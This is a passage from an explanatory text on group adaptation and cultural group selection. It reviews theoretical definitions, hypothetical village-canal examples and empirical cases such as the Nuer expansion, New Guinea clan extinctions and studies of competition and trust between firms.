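Clarke traces the disagreement to the order of events each side expects. For Sober and Wilson, selection between groups first becomes stronger than selection within them. Groups then evolve adaptations, which may include policing, and a policed group that also becomes functionally organised is an organism. For Gardner and Grafen, policing comes first and makes the group a superorganism, and group adaptations evolve afterwards. Clarke finds both accounts consistent. Each follows from a choice about how much internal competition the definition of group adaptation allows.

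She does think that Sober and Wilson's choice has a drawback. Biologists usually expect anything that has adaptations to be an organism, and some define organisms as the things that have adaptations. Under the majority rule, a group can have adaptations without being an organism, so Sober and Wilson need to explain what functional organisation adds.

Evidence can still settle part of the dispute by showing whether those who do the policing gain or lose relative to other members of their group. If village elders punish deserters by taking their cattle for themselves, the elders gain, so the custom could spread even within a village that has no rivals. If punishing deserters leaves the elders worse off than other villagers, something else has to explain why the custom persists, and competition between villages is one candidate.

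Gardner and Grafen's argument also applies most clearly to the policing that first stops the competition. Suppose a group already has effective policing and then evolves a form that uses fewer resources. If everyone in the group still has the same expected success, the new form can spread only by helping the group. It would then seem to be a group adaptation by their definition, even if the original policing was not.

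### What "scope for selection" means

Gardner and Grafen treat clonal groups as the clearest case of group adaptation because all six links hold for them. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, accept the general approach but show that whether clonal groups are the clearest case depends on what "scope for selection" means. They use only the first five links because the sixth follows from IV and V.

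Under the "actual" definition, there is scope for selection only if a gene present in the population is expected to change in frequency. The "possible" definition requires only that some gene would change in frequency if it were present. We can check this by imagining that we put a harmless genetic marker into any animals we like and asking whether the marker would become more or less common.

Grafen needed the "possible" definition for his earlier work on individual organisms. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and B, and animals survive only if they inherit one of each. Individuals then differ greatly in fitness, but A and B can both stay at 50% forever. Under the "actual" definition, there may be no scope for selection here, so link V would fail even for ordinary organisms. Under the "possible" definition there is scope, because a marker that happened to be in the surviving animals would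 become more common.

The choice of definition affects each kind of group differently. In clonal groups where one member gets more food than the others and has more offspring, no existing gene becomes more common within the group, because all members have the same genes. But a marker present only in the well-fed members would become more common, even if every group were optimal. So links I and III fail for these groups on the "possible" definition. Both links hold if all the clones in a group have the same expected success.

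Where competition is repressed, all members of a group do equally well, so a marker cannot spread within it. All five links hold on the "possible" definition, provided link IV does. On the "actual" definition, link V fails. Okasha and Paternotte give the example of groups of four that contain four A animals, four B animals, or two of each. If there is one group of each kind, and members of the mixed group leave 2 offspring each while all others leave 1, the A animals leave 8 offspring in total and so do the B animals. Neither type becomes more common, even though the groups differ in success.

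| | "Actual" definition | "Possible" definition |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal groups | All five links hold if the group's genes alone determine its success | Links I and III fail unless members have equal expected success |
| Groups with repressed competition | Link V fails | All five links hold |

The table lists link IV as holding under repression, contrary to Gardner and Grafen. Okasha and Paternotte point out that individual organisms face a similar problem, since an improvement may require mutations in several genes at once. In his work on individuals, Grafen assumes that such combinations can arise. If we assume that several members of a group can likewise mutate at once, four animals could acquire the new alarm call together, and it could spread. Okasha and Paternotte concede that this assumption may be less plausible for groups, but regard that as an empirical question.

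So clonal groups are the clearest cases of group adaptation on the "actual" definition, and groups with repressed competition are the clearest on the "possible" one. Okasha and Paternotte don't say which definition is better. They note that some biologists doubt that a clonal group is a superorganism if its members never interact, and so would welcome the result for groups with repressed competition.

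The "possible" definition also makes the limit on internal competition simple. Okasha and Paternotte prove that all five links then hold if and only if there are no differences in fitness within any group. The idea behind the proof is that if some members are fitter than their group's average, we can imagine a marker in exactly those members, and it would spread within the group.

This weakens another of Gardner and Grafen's conclusions. They thought their theory supported measuring group selection with the Price equation rather than with contextual analysis, which separates the effect of an animal's own trait from the effect of its group. Okasha and Paternotte show that either method can express the condition under which the links hold, so the links give no reason to prefer either.

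Even if all the links hold, groups may not be well designed. Okasha and Paternotte (2014) make this point about individual organisms in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*. The links hold in the example of animals that need both A and B to survive, but the surviving type can never take over because some of its offspring have two copies of the same version. The links would also hold if all the available phenotypes were poor. The mixed groups of A and B animals raise a similar difficulty for groups, since selection may be unable to make every group the best kind.

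All the links can also hold without any group adaptation. Okasha and Paternotte discuss clonal groups of aphids that have no social behaviour. All the aphids in a group may do equally well because they share the same genes, and some groups may do better than others because their members are individually healthier. Such a group is only what Williams called a herd of fleet deer, a collection of individually adapted organisms.

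To exclude these cases, Okasha and Paternotte add a test based on what would happen if a gene were changed in only some members of a group. If the changed aphids would now do better or worse than their neighbours, their equal success was due to their identical genes. If all members would still do equally well, something about the group must be keeping them equal. The links hold for the right reason only in this second case, which is the only one where Okasha and Paternotte would say that the group has adaptations in Williams's sense.

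## Applying the tests to groups that inherit culture

The tests for group adaptation assume that animals get their traits from their parents, keep them for life and spread them by having offspring. Customs need not work this way. A villager may learn a custom from a neighbour, teach it to people who aren't her children, and drop it ten years later. We can still apply the tests to customs, but only after replacing three concepts they take from genetics: genotype, relatedness and fitness.

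In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014) point out that many researchers had described cultural change as Darwinian without agreeing on what Darwinian terms mean for culture. They use the Price equation to define these terms for a custom that we can measure separately from a person's other customs.

### What replaces genotype, relatedness and fitness

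The genotype is the easiest to replace. We record who follows the custom at a given time instead of which genes an animal has, and whom each person learned the custom from instead of who an animal's parents are. Someone who keeps a custom from one year to the next counts as having learned it from herself.

Cultural relatedness measures how much more alike the members of a group are in some custom than people picked at random from the whole population. Suppose two villages have 100 households each. Everyone in the upper village clears the irrigation canal in early spring, and everyone in the lower village clears it in late spring. All the variation in this custom lies between the villages, so cultural relatedness within them is 1. If 80% of households in the upper village and 20% in the lower one leave their land to the eldest child, relatedness for that custom is 0.36. If half the households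 in each village treat toothache with cloves, relatedness for that custom is 0.

Genetic relatedness varies much less from trait to trait than cultural relatedness does. As Smith explains, most of it comes from common ancestry, so it is usually close to the proportion of genes that two relatives share across the whole genome. Full sisters have a relatedness of about 0.5 for nearly every trait. El Mouden and colleagues show that cultural relatedness need not follow genetic relatedness. For example, two brothers may belong to rival religions while each shares his religion with thousands of strangers.

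A person's cultural fitness is the number of people who follow a custom because they learned it from that person. It can differ from biological fitness, which depends on how many children the person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* discusses Italian women who learned from their peers to have small families. Suppose that half the women in a town have one daughter each and the other half have two. If daughters copied their mothers, the share of women with small families would fall from a half to a third. But women with small families may have more time to teach and to run the town's associations. If two thirds of the girls copy them, small families become more common, because these women have twice the cultural fitness of the others, though only half the biological fitness.

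El Mouden and colleagues conclude that selection on customs maximises cultural fitness, and that genes will evolve to make people resist customs that reduce their biological fitness. This raises the question of why people learn from anyone but their parents. According to the Encyclopedia, Boyd and Richerson answer that such learning does more good than harm overall, even if people sometimes pick up customs that leave them with fewer children.

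In *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, Micheletti (2020) argues that cultural group selection theory mixes up two processes. In the first, a culturally inherited custom spreads because it helps the people who follow it survive and have children. In the second, it spreads because it attracts learners. He thinks modellers have neglected the first.

The choice of measure also matters for groups. The members of a celibate monastery have no children, but the monastery can last for centuries if it keeps recruiting. A rule that attracts recruits could be a group adaptation if we measure success in cultural terms, but we would miss it if we counted only the members' offspring.

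### When people change their minds or copy another group

In the altruism example, offspring always matched their parents, so the within-group part of the Price equation was entirely due to selection. But people can change their customs. If a travelling doctor persuades 20 households in the upper village to start using cloves, the remedy becomes more common there, even though the households that already used cloves did no better than anyone else. The within-group part of the equation includes this change, so it no longer measures only selection within groups. El Mouden and colleagues argue that such changes are much more important for culture than for genes, and that researchers therefore need different methods for the two.

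Copying between groups makes the accounting even harder. Suppose people in the lower village notice the upper village's better harvests, and their assembly switches every household to early clearing. The share of households that clear early rises from 0.5 to 1, although nobody is born, dies or moves house.

- If each household counts as its own descendant, the two villages are equally successful. The whole change of +0.5 is then within groups, because it happened inside the lower village.
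- If each household counts as the descendant of whoever it learned from, the upper village has left two villages' worth of descendants and the lower village none. The whole change is then between groups.

The second method fits what Boyd and Richerson mean by the copying of successful groups, but we can use it only if we know who copied whom. Jason Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, raises a related objection to one of their models, in which people prefer to copy individuals who are doing well, including those in neighbouring groups, and cooperative groups have more such individuals. Collins thinks it is unclear at what level selection is happening in this model. Richerson and colleagues define group selection broadly, following George Price, who devised the equation, and use the term wherever there is heritable variation between entities above the individual.

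### Selection among stable norms

Boyd and Richerson's best-known argument avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns groups in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour. The usual objection to group selection, that selfish members do better inside every group, therefore doesn't apply.

Suppose, for example, that clearing a stretch of the canal takes two households, which the village matches at random. If both come early, each gets a harvest worth 3. If both come late, each gets only 2, because some seedlings have dried out. If they come at different times, neither can shift the stones alone, and both get 0. No household in either village would then want to be the only one to change its habits.

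Now suppose each village grows in proportion to its harvest. The upper village produces three new households for every two the lower village produces, so the share of households that clear early rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Relative success is 1.2 for the upper village and 0.8 for the lower, which gives a between-group change of +0.10. The within-group change is zero because each village is still uniform. After ten rounds, more than 98% of all households clear early, although no household has changed its habits.

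The anthropologist Joseph Henrich raises this kind of case in a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of group selection. Henrich says Pinker leaves out the situation in which processes within groups produce no net change, so all the evolutionary change comes from differences in how much each group contributes to the next generation.

Stable norms also help explain why groups stay different when people move between them. Suppose newcomers from the lower village make up 20% of the upper village and go on clearing late. They get 0.4 on average, because four times out of five their partner has already come and gone. Households that clear early get 2.4. The newcomers therefore have reason to switch, and once they do, the village is uniform again. Early clearing is the better choice as long as more than 40% of the village does it.

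An animal keeps its genes when it joins a new group, and natural selection is usually too weak to undo the mixing that migration causes. Boyd and Richerson therefore doubt that selection among stable states is an important force in genetic evolution.

The argument depends on people learning quickly. If newcomers took a generation to adopt local ways and more of them arrived every year, the villages would become alike before competition between them had much effect. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, use this point to answer models in which culture makes cooperation harder to evolve. Those models mostly assume that learning is too slow, compared with migration, to keep groups different. Boyd and colleagues think fast learning is a better assumption for large human societies. But fast learning doesn't always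 favour cooperation, because if people copy whoever is doing best nearby, someone can gain imitators by making their neighbours much worse off.

Groups can also become alike because people everywhere have the same inclinations. For example, most people might prefer to give a little less to a common fund than their local tradition requires. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* models decisions of this kind. In the model, norm reinforcement stops shared biases from eroding local traditions.

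Even lasting differences between groups may matter little if groups compete mainly with neighbours that resemble them. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes this "cancellation effect", which makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though not impossible. A valley full of villages that clear their canals early may outgrow the next valley, but within each valley the villages have no advantage over one another. Wilson (2017) observes in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* that war, by contrast, can turn a small difference between groups into a large difference in survival, because the losers may lose everything.

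### Is the better norm a group adaptation?

Every household in the upper village clears the canal early out of self-interest, since it would get nothing otherwise. But self-interest explains late clearing in the lower village equally well, so it can't explain why early clearing replaced late clearing. In the example, that happened because early clearing was good for the village as a whole: villages that cleared early had better harvests and grew faster.

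The custom therefore passes Sober and Wilson's test. If selection acted only between villages, early clearing would become universal. If it acted only within them, early clearing would stay at 50%, because neither village would change. Early clearing does become nearly universal, so selection between villages explains the outcome. The test does not depend on why each household gets up early in spring.

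Contextual analysis is less helpful here. In uniform villages, each household has the same habit as its village, so a regression cannot separate their effects. Data from mixed villages would make it possible to separate them, but a larger share of early neighbours helps households that clear early and hurts households that clear late, so no single number can describe the group effect. Smith reports that biologists disagree about how to apply Hamilton's rule in such cases, where the value of an action depends on what one's partner does. We can still tell that the group matters in this example, because a household of either kind falls to 0 if it moves to the other village without changing its habits.

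The verdict also depends on history. In a hypothetical set of 100 new villages, the initial share of households that clear early is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Households then switch to whichever habit is working better. Villages that start above 40% end up clearing early and the rest end up clearing late, so about 60 villages will clear early without any competition between villages. A visitor who found early clearing in 60% of villages could not tell whether households switching habits or a round of competition between villages had produced the figure.

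*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* makes a similar objection to theories of punishment. In some models punishment can stabilise any behaviour, so theorists relied on competition between groups to explain why cooperation prevailed. The paper calls that conclusion premature, because punishment within groups may favour cooperation on its own.

Competition between groups matters more as an explanation when the better norm is also the riskier one. Suppose a household that clears late can clear its stretch of canal alone and always gets 2, while the other payoffs stay the same. Clearing early is then worthwhile only if more than two thirds of the village does it, and only about 33 of the 100 new villages would settle on it. If we found that nearly all villages cleared early, self-interest within villages would be a poor explanation, and competition between villages would be a better one.

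### When somebody designed the custom

A simpler explanation to rule out first is that the upper village adopted the custom because people foresaw its benefits. Someone may have noticed that seedlings dry out in late spring and persuaded the assembly to clear the canal earlier. The village would then have the custom even if it never had a rival.

In *When can cultural selection explain adaptation?*, Chellappoo (2022) counts anything well suited to solving a problem as an adaptation, whatever its history. She judges an explanation of an adaptation by how much less surprising it makes that adaptation. Natural selection does very well by this standard because it explains why organisms look designed although nobody designed them. Human societies, however, are full of designers, so people's goals may explain a custom just as well as selection does. When they do, Chellappoo prefers to explain the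 custom by goals, because we use such explanations all the time and they usually work.

Chellappoo's example of a weak selection explanation concerns a law that Maine passed in 1933. The law protected young lobsters and large breeding ones by setting a minimum and a maximum size for lobsters that fishers could sell. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* attributes the law to selection between groups, which overcame the interests of individual fishers after catches had collapsed. Chellappoo explains the law without selection. On her account, many fishers had seen conservation rules as a limit on their profits, until the collapse convinced them that the industry might not survive without such rules. The state's fisheries commissioner, Horatio Crie, then campaigned for the law. Chellappoo finds the law no more surprising on this account than on the selection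 account.

She thinks the case for selection is stronger with cassava, a root crop that contains dangerous amounts of cyanide. The Tukanoans of South America process it in several steps over several days. Henrich argues that no individual could easily have worked out this procedure, because the poisoning is slow and the root loses its bitterness before it is safe. But if people copy their healthier and more successful neighbours, the procedure can spread although nobody knows what it is for. Other researchers dispute the facts and think the Tukanoans carry out the last steps because they like the resulting taste and texture.

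Even if Henrich is right about cassava, the case does not show that groups have adaptations. A family that removes the cyanide from its own food is healthier whatever its neighbours eat. A village of such families is healthy because each family is, just as a herd of fleet deer is fast because each deer is. We can use Chellappoo's comparison to find out whether a custom needed a designer, but we need the earlier tests to find out whether it spread by helping individuals or groups.

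Design and competition can also both help explain a custom. Suppose that ten villages each adopt a different reform of their canal rules, and each reformer is certain his will work. Nine are wrong, and the tenth village gradually takes over the valley. The reformers' goals explain why every village had a reform, but competition between villages explains why this one became common. Chellappoo accepts that selection may explain how widespread a custom is even when it doesn't explain the design, but adds that selection would then explain less than many of its supporters have claimed. *Cultural Selection* argues that cultural selection isn't necessary for explaining cultural adaptation, and recommends explanations that combine it with other processes. The tenth village's reform can count as a group adaptation, but it could not if the other nine villages had adopted it because they understood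 the reformer's reasoning and agreed with him.

### Why one shared custom does not make a unified group

The commentary *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account* applies Gardner and Grafen's stricter standard to humans. Villagers are not clones, and nothing has stopped them from competing over land, marriage partners and status.

If we consider only the canal, the upper village comes close to meeting the conditions. All its members follow the same custom and expect the same harvest from it, and nobody can gain by deviating. But like the animals with the inferior alarm call, a village may be unable to switch to a better custom. If every village cleared its canal late, the first household to come early would get 0 and would soon give up, so villages would not come to differ in a way that competition could select on. An assembly removes this obstacle by switching everyone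 to the new custom on the same day, much as a mutation reaches all members of a clonal group at once.

The village as a whole does not meet the conditions. In Okasha and Paternotte's thought experiment, we put a harmless marker into some members of a group and consider whether it would spread. For a cultural version, suppose that the richest families in the upper village start wearing blue hats. If people copy the rich, blue hats will spread through the village without doing it any good. Some villagers are still more successful than others, so any custom that happens to go with success can spread this way.

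So Gardner and Grafen would deny that the village has any group adaptations, while Sober and Wilson could accept early clearing as one. Sober and Wilson's trait-by-trait approach suits customs better, because cultural relatedness can be 1 for one custom and 0 for the next. Gardner and Grafen's stricter test is still useful for judging whether the village resembles an organism. In an animal, nearly all genes reach the next generation through the same eggs and sperm, so a gene that helps the animal reproduce usually helps its other genes too.

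Customs have no single such route. Clearing the canal early spreads when villages that do it grow, and blue hats spread when people admire the rich. A religion may spread through missionaries who persuade young people to leave their villages, so it can prosper while the villages decline. If a village outgrew its rivals because all its households cleared the canal early, early clearing can be a group adaptation, but that gives us no reason to expect the village's other customs to serve the same purpose.

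## Evidence on whether human group traits were shaped by competition between groups

Suppose an anthropologist finds that villages that clear their irrigation canals early get better harvests and grow faster. She has shown that the custom helps villages. To show that competition between villages shaped it, she also needs evidence that it became common because those villages grew, or because others copied their success. And she has to rule out other reasons why it might be common:

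- By-product: the custom spread along with something else, such as a popular religion that holds its main festival in early spring, and the better harvests are an accident.
- Self-interest: members who gained from the custom introduced it and kept it going. For example, a headman might own the fields that get water first.
- Design: people foresaw that the custom would help the village and adopted it for that reason.

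Comparing isolated villages with villages that have many competitors would help her decide. If headmen or far-sighted assemblies were responsible, both kinds should clear their canals early about equally often. To rule out early clearing being a by-product of the religion, she would need to find villages that have the religion but clear their canals late. She would also need to know about villages that failed, because a custom that is common among survivors may have been just as common among them. Few real cases have records good enough for these comparisons.

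### The Nuer and the Dinka

During the nineteenth century the Nuer, a cattle-herding people in what is now South Sudan, roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly by taking land from the neighbouring Dinka. The two peoples lived in similar country and kept the same animals, so supporters of cultural group selection often cite the expansion as a case where one group's customs helped it displace another.

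In *The Nuer Conquest* (1985), the anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced the expansion to bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. Nuer families expected larger payments than Dinka families did, so they kept larger herds, which needed more dry-season pasture. The Nuer could also assemble larger fighting forces, because their kinship system joined more people into a single tribe.

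Nuer customs clearly spread through competition between groups. Many Dinka joined Nuer communities, willingly or as captives, and they and their children adopted Nuer customs. But this doesn't show that high bridewealth spread because it helped the Nuer. On Kelly's account, bridewealth gave the Nuer a reason to want Dinka land, while their larger tribes helped them to take it. A people that wanted pasture as much but had a weaker army might have ruined itself. High bridewealth may therefore have spread because the Nuer also had better military organisation, just as the punishment of deserters could spread along with stone granaries.

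Kelly thought bridewealth contributed to the victories because the cattle passed between many relatives, which helped hold large kin groups together. Even if he was right, self-interest could explain why the payments were high in the first place, since a bride's father and uncles gain from asking for more cattle whether or not their tribe benefits.

A single expansion can't show which of the winners' customs helped them expand, because all those customs spread at once. A better test would compare many herding peoples, including some with high bridewealth and small tribes and others with low bridewealth and large tribes. The Nuer also had their marriage customs before they expanded, so their conquest made those customs more common but isn't evidence that earlier competition between groups produced them.

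### How fast groups die out in New Guinea

Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson looked for more systematic evidence by collecting ethnographers' reports from New Guinea to find out how often groups there died out (*Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, 1995). Turchin summarises the results in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans disappeared in a 25-year generation. The rates for different peoples ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Typically a clan lost a war with a neighbour, and most of its members fled to relatives in other clans.

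The table shows how long a custom would take to spread from 10% of clans to 90% at these rates. The calculation assumes that clans without the custom have the observed chance of dying out in each generation, that clans with it never die out, and that surviving clans settle the empty land and keep their customs.

| Clans without the custom that die out per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
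|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest rate) | 272 | 6,800 |
| 16.7% (median) | 24 | 600 |
| 31.3% (highest rate) | 12 | 290 |

These estimates are best cases, because no real custom protects a clan completely. A custom that only halved the risk would need about 1,150 years at the median rate. Soltis and his co-authors estimated 500 to 1,000 years for a single trait, and concluded that this kind of selection is too slow to justify treating most features of a culture as beneficial to the group.

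Complex institutions would take even longer to evolve through clan extinction. A hypothetical system of courts with ten parts, each useful only after the previous one has become common, would take 6,000 years to assemble at 600 years per part. That is more than half the time since farming began. If each part only halved the risk of extinction, the courts would take longer than farming has existed. The system could form faster if several parts were useful on their own and spread at the same time. Still, if these rates are typical, group extinction could have spread a few important customs but is unlikely to have built many intricate ones.

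The calculation also assumes that rival clans have different customs, but the extinction rates don't show that they do. Turchin points out that Mae Enga clans mostly fight other clans with the same language and culture. If both sides follow the same marriage rules, the extinction of either clan leaves those rules as common as before. Competition between whole cultures seems to be weak in New Guinea, since more than 1,000 languages survive there. He therefore thinks that the island's wars, however deadly, do little to produce larger societies.

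Turchin does think war produced large states elsewhere. He contrasts New Guinea's mountains and forests with the Eurasian steppe, where speakers of Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic languages and then Russians spread over thousands of kilometres. In 2020 he, Thomas Currie and colleagues tested the idea on 3,000 years of records from Africa and Eurasia. Large societies arose more often where farming was older and where the steppe was nearer, but not where the land was naturally better suited to farming. This fits the view that war favoured large societies, although the study measured war only indirectly, by distance from the steppe. It also didn't identify which institutions competition favoured, or rule out that rulers deliberately built larger states because they feared steppe horsemen.

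### The general case and the dispute over what counts as evidence

Copying and migration can spread customs much faster than extinction can. In 2016, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, assembled evidence for all these forms of competition. They asked five questions:

1. Do people inherit culture in a way that allows it to evolve?
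2. Do they inherit the norms on which institutions depend?
3. Do large groups differ enough in culture for selection to act on the differences?
4. Do groups compete, and does success depend on their culture?
5. Do people have adaptations for cooperation that most plausibly arose through cultural group selection?

Richerson and colleagues say that a "no" to any of these questions would mean we should look to other hypotheses, and they answer "yes" to all five. For the third question, they compare measured cultural differences between groups with the minimum difference needed for a group-beneficial trait to spread. They also list reasons why cultural differences last. For example, complicated institutions depend on knowledge that even insiders can't fully put into words, so outsiders find them hard to copy.

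They acknowledge that they cannot say how much cultural group selection contributed compared with other processes, most of which could have operated alongside it. They also describe much of their evidence as qualitative.

The first three questions test whether cultural group selection is possible, which is worth testing because some critics deny that culture can evolve by selection at all. But the answers would also be "yes" if self-interested elders had written every rule, since the rules would still be norms, children would still learn them, and villages with different elders would still have different rules. The fourth question is a better test of whether competition between groups shaped a trait, although a by-product can also spread when groups compete. Only the fifth compares cultural group selection with its rivals, and the answer depends on how plausible we find them.

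Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton made the bluntest objection in *The sketch is blank*, a commentary published with the article. They argued that there was no evidence that cultural group selection had any role in explaining cooperation. Richerson and colleagues had cited both men's earlier work as supporting a rival theory. It holds that human social instincts evolved in small groups where the same people met repeatedly, and that people now apply those instincts to strangers in cities and on the internet. If the theory is right, large-scale cooperation is a by-product of those instincts.

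The objection is partly fair, because evidence supports a hypothesis only if we would expect it less on the alternatives, and nearly everyone in the dispute expects societies to have different norms. But if people everywhere have much the same instincts, the small-group theory doesn't by itself explain why some societies have better courts or larger armies than others. The claim of "no evidence" therefore seems too strong, at least on why some institutions have spread further than others.

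In their reply to commentators, *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, Richerson and his co-authors argued that selection on groups will occur if groups vary, they pass on their differences, and those differences affect which groups succeed. They also said that most of the commentators accepted some role for such selection.

This argument is valid, but it supports only the claim that competition between groups spreads beneficial traits. As with the dark moths, competition might have made good courts common after judges, merchants and kings had worked out how to run them.

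Another commentary, *Self-interested agents create, maintain, and modify group-functional culture*, by Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham, argues for such an alternative. Smith also suspects that self-interested people design many useful rules. These explanations are hardest to rule out where customs spread fastest. Richerson and colleagues observe that human choices drive both copying and migration. If a town adopts its neighbour's courts because its people see that merchants prefer them, competition, foresight and self-interest have all played a part.

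### Wilson's argument that cultures work like species

Wilson (2013), in *Human Cultures are Primarily Adaptive at the Group Level*, starts from whole cultures instead of single traits. He notes that biologists must test separately whether each feature of a species is an adaptation, but can take for granted that the species as a whole is well adapted. For example, the water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of ponds, has feet that repel water strongly enough to support 16 water striders. It also has to find food, avoid predators and survive the winter, and it would not exist if it weren't good at most of these things.

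He then applies the same reasoning to cultures. People in the Arctic need to know how to build kayaks, sew warm clothing, hunt, navigate and get along with each other, and a culture that lacked this knowledge would have disappeared.

The comparison so far doesn't show whether cultures are adapted at the level of the group or the individual. Wilson says that water striders are mostly adapted as individuals and honeybees mostly as colonies. He puts human cultures with the honeybees because he thinks the capacity for culture is itself a group adaptation. On his account, early humans learned to restrain bullies, so members of a group could no longer do well at each other's expense and had to succeed mainly by working together. He sees teaching, shared symbols and cumulative culture as forms of cooperation that evolved as a result.

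For support, Wilson relies partly on the Ernst Strüngmann Forum, a conference where 45 scientists spent five days in four working groups on social structure, technology and science, language, and religion. Wilson reports that all four groups agreed that human cultures are adaptive mainly at the group level, though he invites the participants to disagree with him. In a commentary on Wilson's article, Martin Hewson points out that the word "adaptation" does not appear in the conference report that Wilson quotes.

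Agreement among 45 people is weak evidence when nobody chose them to represent the whole field. Stephen Sanderson, another commentator, remarked that it would be easy to find 45 others who think group selection explains nothing. A bigger problem is that the argument from survival shows only that an Arctic culture lets people live in the Arctic. A kayak benefits the hunter who owns one, whether or not his neighbours have them. Wilson anticipates this objection and replies that it takes a whole culture to develop a kayak, even if individuals use it for personal gain. That is true, but needing a group to develop a tool doesn't mean the tool exists because it helped that group outcompete others.

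Sanderson makes a similar point about cooperation in the Arctic, where nobody could survive alone and so each person has reason enough to cooperate. Mark Pagel adds that helpful people gain a good reputation and receive help in return. He accepts that many human traits make groups more successful, but denies that people evolved to sacrifice their own interests to the group. These arguments don't count against group adaptations that also suit every member, such as the better of two stable norms, but they do show that we can't infer competition between groups from cooperation within them.

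Wilson's best evidence comes from the history of religion, because it includes movements that failed. In the nineteenth century William Miller, a farmer in New York State, persuaded thousands of people that Jesus was about to return. They made decisions that helped neither themselves nor their communities, and the movement collapsed when the predicted day passed. Several splinter groups kept the belief but changed other things. One of them, the Seventh-day Adventist Church, combined the belief with healthy eating, schools and hospitals, and became one of the fastest-growing religions in the world.

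This is a real case of variation followed by different rates of success, but the Adventists could have grown because healthy eating and schooling attracted individuals, and the church's leaders may have founded hospitals because they expected the hospitals to help. The Millerites did not lose to a rival, and Michael Hochberg and Harvey Whitehouse note in their commentary that a religion can die out simply because members leave. Wilson also says that most enduring religions function well as groups, but endurance is partly what he means to explain. A fair test would start with a list of new religions and check whether those with practices that benefit the group lasted longer.

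Matthew Zefferman agrees that selection on groups is important in cultural evolution, but asks what Wilson thinks it is more important than. He uses war as an example. Raiding may benefit a group when its neighbours are peaceful but do more harm than good when they are warlike too, so competition can leave a mixture of warlike and peaceful groups. Within warlike groups, some men stay at home despite punishment. Zefferman doubts that it helps to call the outcome a group adaptation, or to call it an individual adaptation if 51% of the men shirk. Sanderson adds that many wars enriched rulers who forced their subjects to fight, and in those wars the rules that produced large armies may have served the rulers rather than the group.

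The forum's first working group wrote, in a report that Wilson quotes, that people may change their institutions to suit their preferences in the short run, but that institutions last in the long run only if they help groups do better than other groups. Wilson emphasises the second claim, but the first leaves considerable room for people to design their institutions. If New Guinea's extinction rates are a guide and copying plays no part, the long run could be a thousand years, which is longer than most institutions we can observe today have existed.

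### Competition between firms

Business firms fail much faster than clans, so the effects of competition should be visible within years. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) make use of this faster turnover in *The origins of human prosociality*. They reason that free riders always threaten a cooperative group, so cooperation should last only where groups still compete. They therefore predict more cooperative attitudes among people who work in competitive industries. They measure these attitudes with a survey question about whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful.

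Francois and colleagues began with 614 American workers who took part in the General Social Survey in 2004. For each worker's industry, they calculated the share of sales that did not go to the 50 largest firms. In industries where this share was 10 percentage points higher, the proportion of workers who said that people can be trusted was about 1.9 percentage points higher. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for workers' personal characteristics and workplaces. They regard this as their weakest test, because something else might influence both the industry and the trust.

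Changes in banking law gave Francois and colleagues better evidence. From the 1970s on, American states began to admit banks from other states, in different years. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. The share of people who trusted others barely moved for three years after a state changed its law, then began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimate the increase at 1.6 percentage points a year. ProSocial World (2021), an organisation that promotes the use of evolutionary ideas in communities, describes a rise from 50% to at least 62% after about a decade. There was no such trend before the reforms, and the comparison accounts for national trends and steady differences between states.

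They also followed individual Germans from 2003 to 2013, using data on competition in 50 industries. People who moved to a more competitive industry became more trusting. Finally, they ran an experiment in France with a public goods game, in which each player divides money between themselves and a pot that benefits the whole group. When they increased competition between groups, players more often said afterwards that people can be trusted.

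These results make a good case that competition between groups increases trust inside them. It is less clear that selection is responsible. Selection would require firms with less trusting workforces to fail more often or to copy their rivals, but the surveys recorded only workers' answers. The German workers, whose answers changed after they changed jobs, may have adopted norms that selection had already spread in their new industry, or learned that colleagues cooperate more when the firm has strong rivals.

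The laboratory results make the second explanation more likely. Francois and colleagues suggest that competition made players cooperate more, which led them to expect cooperation from others. This can happen in a single session without any group replacing another. In a similar experiment, *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that competition greatly increased contributions even though the experimenters formed new groups in every round. Groups that last for one round can't pass on norms to later groups. The players contributed more because competition made it profitable to help their own group.

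*Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* describes an experiment in which the lowest-earning third of groups had to leave after ten rounds. Under this rule, players contributed 92% of their money on average, compared with 35% or 36% in two of the treatments without it. But they contributed almost everything from the start, before any group had left, so the threat of elimination was enough to change their behaviour. Managers and workers in firms may likewise cooperate because they can foresee bankruptcy.

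The three-year delay after bank reform fits selection, because new firms take time to drive out old ones, but it fits slow learning equally well. Researchers could tell the two apart by measuring trust in many firms before a reform and then recording which ones survive. Under selection, average trust should rise because low-trust firms close, whereas if people are responding to incentives, it should rise even among the firms that stay open.

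### Can competition produce cooperation on its own?

The evidence from firms concerns competition in the present. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) ask which past conditions could have produced people who cooperate even with someone they expect to meet only once. They use computer simulations and an experiment, both based on the same game, to compare competition between groups with the theory that human instincts evolved among people who met repeatedly.

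Suppose two players each have 10 coins. The first player can give some to the second, and the experimenter doubles the gift. The second player can then give some of her own 10 coins in return, and the experimenter doubles that gift too. If both give all 10 coins, each ends up with 20. If the first player gives all 10 and the second gives nothing, the second has 30 and the first has none. A player's strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's latest gift.

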